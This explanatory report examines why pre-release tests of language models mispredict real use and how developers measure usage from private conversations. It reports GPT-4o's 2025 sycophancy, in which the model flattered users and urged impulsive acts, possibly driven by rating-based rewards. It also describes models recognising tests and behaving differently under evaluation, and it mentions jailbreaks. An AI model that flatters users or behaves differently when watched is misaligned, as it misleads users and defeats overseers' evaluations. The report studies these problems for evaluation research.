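# Measuring the gap between pre-release evaluation and real use of language models

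## Test questions, real use and the gap between them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. People use it by writing to it in ordinary language. In pre-release evaluation, the developer's staff give the model questions and tasks they have chosen and grade its replies. After release, the public asks different questions in different circumstances, so those grades may be a poor guide to the model's new replies. The gap is the difference between how often the model fails in the developer's tests and how often it fails in real use.

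### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The fullest account of what followed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's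 first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the release, OpenAI staff tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with the harm that a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, a small number of real users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who received it seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model. Some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though several worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although other researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the designers'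 unmeasured concerns and released the model. A week later, it called that the wrong decision.

### Two mixes of questions

A prompt is the text a user sends. A conversation is a series of prompts and replies, and the model normally receives the earlier turns as input when it writes the next reply. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark tasks resemble the tasks people want done but are not identical to them, so a high score means little without some reason to think it carries over to real use. A stress test is an evaluation that uses hard, hostile or high-severity cases to provoke failures. Developers publish the results of such evaluations in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release.

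Most of the numbers in a system card are averages, and an average depends on what goes into it. Let x stand for one occasion of use: the prompt, together with everything else the model receives, such as earlier turns, stored facts about the user and the output of tools. Let h(x) be the probability that the reply to x fails, with a fixed grader (a person or another model) deciding what counts as failure. Write Q(x) for the share of the test that x makes up and P(x) for its share of real use. Q is the test distribution and P the usage distribution, and the average failure rate under each is an expected value:

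E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x) h(x)  (in the test)

E_P[h] = Σ P(x) h(x)  (in use)

The notation comes from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, where h stands specifically for harm. Kaur uses it in an argument that needs no data. Suppose that every failure falls in some class of inputs A, and that A makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. Then E_Q[h] is close to zero and E_P[h] can be close to one. Passing any number of test questions therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is a reason to think that P and Q are alike in the respects that matter.

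### Where the gap comes from

The most obvious source of the gap is that people ask different questions from those in the tests. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, found that about 60% of the questions in a climate benchmark are fact look-ups. That share is about 40 percentage points higher than among the climate questions people put to chatbots, where they more often want advice or a piece of writing. As an invented example, suppose a model fails on 2% of fact look-ups and 10% of everything else. Because the mix of questions differs, the same model would have an average failure rate of 5.2% on a test with 60% look-ups and 8.4% in real use with 20%.

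*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark that covers the right range of questions in the wrong proportions from one that omits part of that range. The first problem is milder, because an analyst who knows the true proportions can reweight the results. Reweighting can't produce a failure rate for a kind of question that was never asked. Wrong proportions can still mislead a buyer if nobody corrects for them. Two models may be nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions but differ clearly on the harder ones the buyer has in mind.

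A model's answer to the same question can also change with the setting. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ask benchmark questions from their own accounts, and the answers sometimes differed markedly from those of a model with no user history. A typical benchmark asks each question in its own blank session, while real use involves memory, tools and long conversations. In the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI saw cases in which stored user memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

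A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The ability to recognise tests does not show that a model behaves differently in them, but there is some separate evidence that models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues altered a model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it runs, and its outputs moved towards those it gives in ordinary use.

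Outside evaluators already discount their own results for such reasons. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these mentions and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

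One line of algebra holds all of this. Write h_test(x) for the failure rate on x inside a test, and h_use(x) for the rate on the same x in real use. Then:

E_P[h_use] − E_Q[h_test] = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) h_use(x) + Σ Q(x) (h_use(x) − h_test(x))

The sum containing P(x) − Q(x) covers differences of question and setting, since x includes both. The other sum is the effect of test recognition. A model can react only to what it receives, so if x contained everything the model receives, h_test and h_use could not differ. In practice, models recognize tests through cues that an analyst would not think to list as part of the question. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 relied largely on exam-style phrasing and on requests to produce a file with a name like "solution.py". How much of the gap falls in each sum therefore depends on how finely the analyst describes x. The split is still useful because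 the remedies differ, and better-chosen questions will not reduce test recognition if they still look like exam questions.

The GPT-4o update fits this scheme only in part. Its fixed question sets missed the problem, but so did the A/B test, which took its conversations from real users in their real settings and so came about as close to P as a trial before full release can. The fault in the A/B test lay in h, because a sample of real use can measure only the failures that somebody has thought to grade. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and patterns of use, and people often approve of a reply that flatters them. OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training, so the test partly scored the model on something it had already been trained to do well on. OpenAI suspects that this reward signal helped to cause the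 sycophancy.

### Tests that are unrepresentative on purpose

A gap between P and Q is not in itself a defect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives two purposes for pre-release tests: to see how a model responds in situations that are very unlikely to arise in ordinary traffic, and to learn which undesired behaviours the model has and how often they will occur. Stress tests serve the first purpose because their makers include many cases in Q that are rare in P.

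The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results for both difficult test conversations and prompts broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic. On the difficult conversations, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled poorly, GPT-5.5 stayed within the harassment policy 82.2% of the time, a failure rate of 17.8%. On the representative prompts, OpenAI estimates that a grader would mark about 0.056% of turns as potential violations. The first rate is nearly 320 times the second. This ratio is rough, since OpenAI calls the method behind the smaller number experimental and warns of significant bias in some of its estimates, but the bias would have to be extraordinarily large to explain the whole difference.

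The failure rate on the difficult set is useless for predicting how often users will encounter violations, but it helps compare models. At a rate of 0.056%, a sample of 10,000 ordinary turns would contain five or six violations, too few to tell one model from the next. On the difficult set, GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time, a difference that can be detected with far fewer conversations. OpenAI introduced the difficult set for this reason, after its models had come close to perfect scores on an older and easier one.

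Comparisons between models on a stress test are also biased, however. A prompt often gets into the set because an earlier model failed on it. That model will then look worse than it is beside a newer model with different weaknesses, which the prompts weren't selected to expose. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect for one set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), noting that low scores for two older models were to be expected because the attacks had been designed to defeat earlier models.

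Real use (P) also includes people who are trying to extract something dangerous. Kaur observes that a set of hostile prompts could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still resemble what real attackers send. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Readers go wrong when they take a stress-test score for a rate in ordinary use, or take a low rate in ordinary use as proof that a safeguard will hold under attack.

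### The order of work

Anyone measuring the gap must first choose which product, users and months to study, and whether to count messages, conversations or people. These choices limit every later claim. The rates that Williams and colleagues report, for example, cover only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, API use and any conversation with a file attached.

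The investigator then takes a random sample from the population, handling it in a way that protects the privacy of the people in it. The sample gives an estimate of P, which the investigator can compare with Q. The comparison measures both coverage, which is the fraction of real-use categories that the test set includes at all, and how much the shares differ within the categories it includes.

The investigator then has to estimate how much the difference in shares affects the score. If a model fails equally often on every kind of question, the two averages will agree however much P and Q differ. If the failure rate varies by kind of question and the test has too few of the kinds on which the model does badly, the test will understate how often the model fails in use. In the climate example above, the effect was an increase from 5.2% to 8.4%.

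When nobody has used a model yet, there is no P to sample, so evaluators have to forecast it from past use. Records of past use can supply a set of weights, or they can be replayed, with the new model answering recorded conversations from an older one. These records can go out of date as use changes. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, that it had seen much less of this a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

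The last step is to check the forecast against real traffic, using the same grader and definitions. Williams and colleagues settle both before release. Afterwards they check whether their list omitted any important misbehaviour, whether each known misbehaviour rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI ran a simpler check of this kind for GPT-5 in August 2025. It measured sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that could elicit it, and the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the then-current GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the fixed set scored replies to provocative messages, while the A/B tests measured how common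 sycophancy was in randomly sampled replies. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a better result on the fixed set was to be expected, and the measurement on real traffic deserves more weight.

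## Summarising private conversations without reading them

Estimating the usage distribution P requires knowing what people ask, which is recorded in conversations they regard as private. Developers therefore use aggregate analysis, in which software sorts the conversations and people see only results for groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, give two further reasons for this approach. Reading other people's chats is repetitive and sometimes distressing, and users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, built the Clio system for this kind of analysis and now calls it Anthropic Insights.

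### How Clio sorts conversations

A run of Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes of each, called "facets", such as the language, the number of turns or the task. Ordinary code can count turns. For most other facets, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the transcript and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions are to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names, places and other identifying details, and describe harmful requests plainly.

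Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The analyst sets k according to the size of the sample, and k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. The clusters also depend on the question, so the same conversations are grouped differently if the analyst asks how users write their prompts instead of what topic they discuss.

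Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so the analyst never sees a subject that only one person raised, however often they raised it. For each remaining cluster, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. The same model, with a different prompt, then rates each name and description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes clusters that still contain private information.

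Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 related clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent category and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of categories shrinks by a constant ratio at each level. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels in total, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100. Labels lose detail at higher levels. In one public example, a user asked why their crew in a video game would want ranked matches when the top crews were online. Clio filed this under competitive gaming strategies at the bottom level and under creating and analysing "diverse media content and entertainment" at the top.

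Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, nearly all of it for the model that reads the transcripts.

These privacy steps apply to research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A few of these staff may read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged.

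### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To check the summaries, Anthropic's staff had to read some conversations. They compared 200 transcripts, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software, with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

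The team tested the whole chain on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. The team attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material. Both scores probably overstate Clio's accuracy in real use. Claude wrote each conversation to fit a single category, and although Clio formed its own small clusters, the team gave it the list of true subjects to file them under, which it doesn't have when it explores real traffic.

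To test Clio's privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. The figure was about 1.5% for the summaries and zero for the cluster descriptions that analysts see. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test items, but the team had made the unsafe items by inserting invented personal details into safe descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to spot. The team offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because the standard guarantees are difficult to apply to free text like Clio's output.

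### Starting from fixed categories

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, chose the categories before looking at the data. Their main sample is a random selection of messages that people sent on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal information from the messages, and a language model then labelled each one using five classifiers, which are prompts that each ask one question and allow only certain answers. They record:

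- whether the message is part of paid work;
- which of 24 topics it concerns;
- whether the user is asking for information, asking the model to produce something, or only expressing something;
- which work activity it matches in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in their jobs, with 333 possible answers;
- how satisfied the user seems to be with the exchange.

The model labelled one message at a time but could see up to ten earlier ones. This was a compromise, because a message often makes no sense on its own, while some people use one long conversation for many unrelated subjects.

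According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), the company's Privacy Filter tool masks personal information such as names and phone numbers, and can tell an official business address from a private person's contact details. But masking offers limited protection. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, after its creators had carried out one round of removing personal information. More than 70% of the queries still contained detectable personal information, and almost 15% mentioned a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a filter for names and numbers would not catch. Much of the privacy protection in the ChatGPT study therefore comes from having no researcher read the messages and reporting only totals.

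To compare usage across occupations and levels of education, the researchers also had to link messages to facts about the people who sent them. They did this in a protected environment called a data clean room. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, they could run only pre-approved queries and received results only for groups of at least 100 users.

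Fixed categories produce numbers, so a developer can add random noise to them to protect privacy. OpenAI does this in Signals, a public data series that applies the ChatGPT study's prompts to 100,000 messages a month. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one message can affect the published results. A message can appear in at most 21 of the tallies, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. Its greatest combined effect is therefore √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87, and OpenAI scales the noise to that figure. OpenAI sets the privacy parameter ε to 2, so including or omitting a message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a very small allowance. The guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds.

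The ban on reading messages made the labels harder to check. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on conversations from WildChat, not on messages from their own sample. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the method, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the labellers' agreement was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. If people can hardly agree on what a good interaction is, their labels are not a firm standard for judging the model's. The topic shares are more reliable, though those for categories with unclear boundaries could be off by a fair amount.

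The same blogger invented a conversation about work that ended with a casual remark, and the classifier labelled it as not work. The study counts messages, and each earlier message in such a conversation had its own chance of selection, so this error matters less than it might seem.

### What each method misses

Clustering can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Clio once grouped conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have passed them all. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

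Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Staff compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated those conversations. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

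A fixed list of topics does not show subjects that lack their own category. None of the 24 ChatGPT topics is sexual content, which would presumably end up under fiction, role-play or "other". *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) objects that AI companies' recent usage reports do not mention erotic material. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about political content, which the developers' reports do not estimate. Clustering can reveal such subjects, but the company still decides whether to publish them. The Clio paper mentions sexually explicit role-play in its account of abuse, but not in its overview of what people use Claude for.

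Clusters are much worse for measuring how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Small changes in how Claude words its summaries can split one subject among several clusters, and a small cluster may combine unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A subject's share may therefore appear to rise only because conversations were sorted differently. OpenAI uses the same prompts every month, so its results are comparable over time, at least while the model applying them stays the same. A fixed classifier can also count a rare behaviour if somebody has defined it, whereas Clio removes clusters that are too small. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and clusters to show what each category contains.

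### What to count, and whose conversations

Even with perfect labels, the answer depends on the unit. Suppose that one person spends an afternoon writing a program in a single conversation and sends 40 messages. Another asks ten unrelated questions over lunch, each in a new conversation of one message. The coding conversation runs to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and each question with its answer takes 500. If a session means one sitting, the shares are:

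| Unit | Coding | Questions | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Sessions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Messages | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Tokens | 60,000 | 5,000 | 92% |

A sampling method can change the unit being counted without anyone saying so. For its overview of one million Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic sampled conversations directly, which in this example would make coding 9% of the sample. For its comparison of languages, it sampled Claude's replies and then kept one entry per conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. If every reply has a 1% chance of selection, the 40-reply coding conversation has a 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, chance of being included, while each question has a 1% chance. Over many such pairs of users, coding would make up about 77% of the sample.

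The right unit for the shares depends on how they will be used. If h(x) is the chance that a single reply fails, P has to give shares of replies. For example, a model might fail on 5% of its coding replies and 1% of its answers to questions. If coding makes up 80% of replies but 10% of conversations, and questions make up the rest, users meet a failure in 4.2% of replies. Weighting the same two rates by conversations would give 1.4%.

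Developers' reports also use different labels. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that all match conversations to O*NET. Anthropic reported results for specific tasks, Microsoft for broader work activities, and OpenAI for still broader groups of those activities. A difference between two companies' figures may therefore reflect their choice of labels more than any difference between their users.

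All of these studies leave some users out. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. The ChatGPT study excluded business, education and API traffic too. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that the study also left out people who were not logged in, those under 18, deleted or banned accounts, and users who had opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI acknowledges that leaving enterprise messages out of Signals probably understates business use. The effect of the opt-outs is harder to judge, though people who handle confidential material have an obvious reason to opt out. Removing banned accounts excludes some of the people whose misuse the company detected, which makes it harder to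 estimate how often a model receives harmful requests.

A sample from about a week can also be a poor guide to the months after a new model's release, even if it describes that week well. The million conversations in Clio's overview come from eight days in October 2024. A later Anthropic sample of the same size covers 4 to 11 August 2025, when many schools were closed, and Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for tutoring follow the school year.

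### Outside researchers in 2026

Until 2026, the companies decided which questions to study with their data. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outsiders had carried out public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

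Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how access worked. Each group submitted a proposal and a set of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. The groups tested and revised their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using only conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. All computation stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the groups received only tallies and cluster descriptions.

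Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing it and changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of clusters in each study, mainly those that explained how users had got round safeguards. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

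The Stanford group reported that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Friction was common but often useful, because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

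The Oxford group studied users' feelings. Users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back in conversations where it refused or disagreed. The mixture of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled what a separate study had found in everyday web browsing. The same model labelled both Claude's behaviour and users' moods from the same transcripts, so part of the association between them could come from the labelling.

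METR used Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also checked the method on tasks from an earlier study of developers, where Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times. The Oxford and METR groups had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic published these results in August.

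For the privacy audit, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the clusters it planned to publish, and asked them to identify users. They could not identify any, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Although this exposed no person or organisation, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will hide more of the unusual behaviour that a safety researcher might want to see. The audit tested whether outsiders could identify users from published results, and did not examine how Anthropic itself handles conversations.

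The pilot took about six months from the first partnerships in February to publication, including about 60 days for the groups to analyse their results. Anthropic calls the pilot resource-intensive and slow by the company's standards, and has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

### Who holds the data and who labels it

Critics object that the companies control the evidence. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, as saying that no independent source can corroborate the companies' reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose *How People Use ChatGPT* shares its main title with a separate OpenAI study, complain that outsiders receive summary statistics they cannot re-analyse. The two researchers instead collected 202,590 conversations directly from 1,252 users in four countries. Reuel's own project, the AI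 Observatory, combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. Such collections let outsiders read the text, but they are small and their contributors are not a random sample of users.

The companies can reply that they publish their prompts, that Signals is open to anyone, and that Anthropic has now let outsiders choose the questions and released the results they received. This answers the complaint about who sets the agenda better than the one about verification. Anthropic drew the samples, paid for the runs, had the final say on what to release, and picked the three groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. An outsider who suspected a mistake in the labels still could not check them against the conversations.

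The labels come from the developer's own model, which might make the same errors as the model it is describing. Human checks of the topic labels are fairly reassuring, but Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures do not apply to behaviour, because it never validated questions about the model's conduct or the user's emotions. Much of the Oxford study relies on such questions. The known errors tend to make Claude look worse. If researchers ask for a fault in every conversation, Claude will supply one, and it can describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow an answer of "nothing notable" and not to treat cluster sizes as measurements of how often harm occurs. These limits make Clio much better for estimating P, the mix of requests, than h, the rate at which replies fail.

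Errors in a question's wording are especially hard to catch. Anthropic's researchers refine a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked on WildChat's more casual conversations gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had led Claude to describe the conversations wrongly.

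## What the published analyses say people ask

### ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues sampled consumer ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed near 29%.

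Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work grew from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold. If the model had failed on the same fraction of work messages throughout, the number of failures at work would also have more than tripled, even though work's share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%.

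OpenAI's Signals data extend the series into autumn 2026. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, the trade journalist Rijo (2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. In *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, Rijo (2026) reports that work's share of consumer requests has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%.

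These numbers do not form a continuous series with those of the 2025 study. For July 2024, Signals put writing at 34%, while Chatterji and colleagues put it at 36%. With about 100,000 messages a month, random sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps a different labelling model or a slightly different set of users. The share of work use fell by about 20 points in each series, but the 2025 study ended at 27%, so adding the newer 32.2% to the end of it would make work use appear to have grown.

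OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests from consumers in nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions is the most common activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

A new feature can also shift the mix of requests within months. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and by August messages involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of the ChatGPT total worldwide, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (IT之家, 2026).

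The one large outside check on these figures is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which a panel of US volunteers shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten. Chatterji and colleagues had put health, fitness, beauty and self-care together at 5.7% of messages, within the much larger topic of practical guidance. The two results can both be right, since the Rutgers panel is American and self-selected, and Rutgers counts conversations by their main subject. Health's rank also depends heavily on the choice of categories, because it comes first only when it isn't grouped into a larger topic.

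### Claude

Anthropic tracks the use of Claude in its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to the tasks in O*NET. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Economic primitives* that computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% in March. Education was the second-largest group, at 15%. Fixing software errors was the most common single task, at 6%. On the API, computer and mathematical tasks made up 46% of records, and office and administrative support made up 13%.

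The Index also measures how concentrated use is. The ten most common tasks accounted for 21% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November. Their share fell to 19% in the sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, analysed in *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026). On the API, the top ten's share rose from 28% in August 2025 to 32% in November and 33% in February. More than 3,000 different work tasks appear on Claude.ai, and even in November 2025, when use there was most concentrated, about three quarters of conversations fell outside the top ten.

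Anthropic attributes the February drop partly to coding that moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. The broad figures barely show this move, since computer and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. A few very common coding tasks may have shrunk while the group as a whole held steady. The figures show the other explanations more clearly. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

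In the February sample, 44% of the newest users' conversations with Claude were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. The second figure leaves out people who signed up then but stopped using Claude, so the difference doesn't show that people use it less for personal matters as they gain experience. Overall usage can change because the mix of new and longer-term users changes, even if nobody's habits do.

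The API figures also depend on what counts as one task. Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call separately. Work on one program can therefore end up in several categories, which makes API use look less concentrated than it would if Anthropic labeled each job as a whole.

### Chat and agents

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude. Most use had been conversation a year earlier, but a growing share was now agentic sessions, in which the model works through a long task with little supervision. These sessions took place in Claude Code or in Cowork, a product for general office work. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

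Claude Cowork has its own mix of uses. Xponent21's *What Do People Use Claude Cowork For?* cites a July 2026 Anthropic study of 1.2 million sessions. Business processes and operations made up 33.4% of them, content creation and copywriting 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%.

The June edition of the Index introduced a classifier for what each conversation produced. In chat and Cowork together, it found some output in 93% of conversations. Explanations led with 17%, followed by documents and reports with 15% and guidance with 11%. Purpose made a large difference:

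| Purpose of the conversation | Explanations | Documents and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 9% | 20% |
| Coursework | 20% | 21% |
| Personal | 25% | 6% |

Code and other technical work were the output of about 17% of conversations, whereas computer and mathematical tasks had a 35% share on Claude.ai in February. The addition of Cowork and the passage of a few months may explain some of the difference, but the labels also differ. For example, asking what an error message means is a computing task, but its output is an explanation. A report could therefore accurately use either figure for the share of coding in much the same traffic.

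Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegate more when producing the same thing. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose the more capable Opus models far more often, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations using the Sonnet model.

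For an evaluator, that split matters more than the size of the gap, which is modest on a five-point scale. A test set could match the mix of outputs in Claude Code exactly and still present each task as a 13-round chat, in which the user would catch many of the model's mistakes.

### Two providers side by side

Four categories look alike in the ChatGPT and Claude figures, but the ChatGPT figures are shares of messages or requests on consumer plans, and the Claude figures are shares of conversations.

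| Category | ChatGPT | Claude | Where the definitions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 32.2% (Signals, reported October 2026) | 46% (Claude.ai, February 2026) | OpenAI has two classes, work and non-work; Anthropic has a third, coursework |
| Learning | 10% (May 2024 to June 2025) | 12% (Claude.ai, February 2026) | OpenAI counts tutoring and teaching for any purpose; Anthropic counts coursework of any kind |
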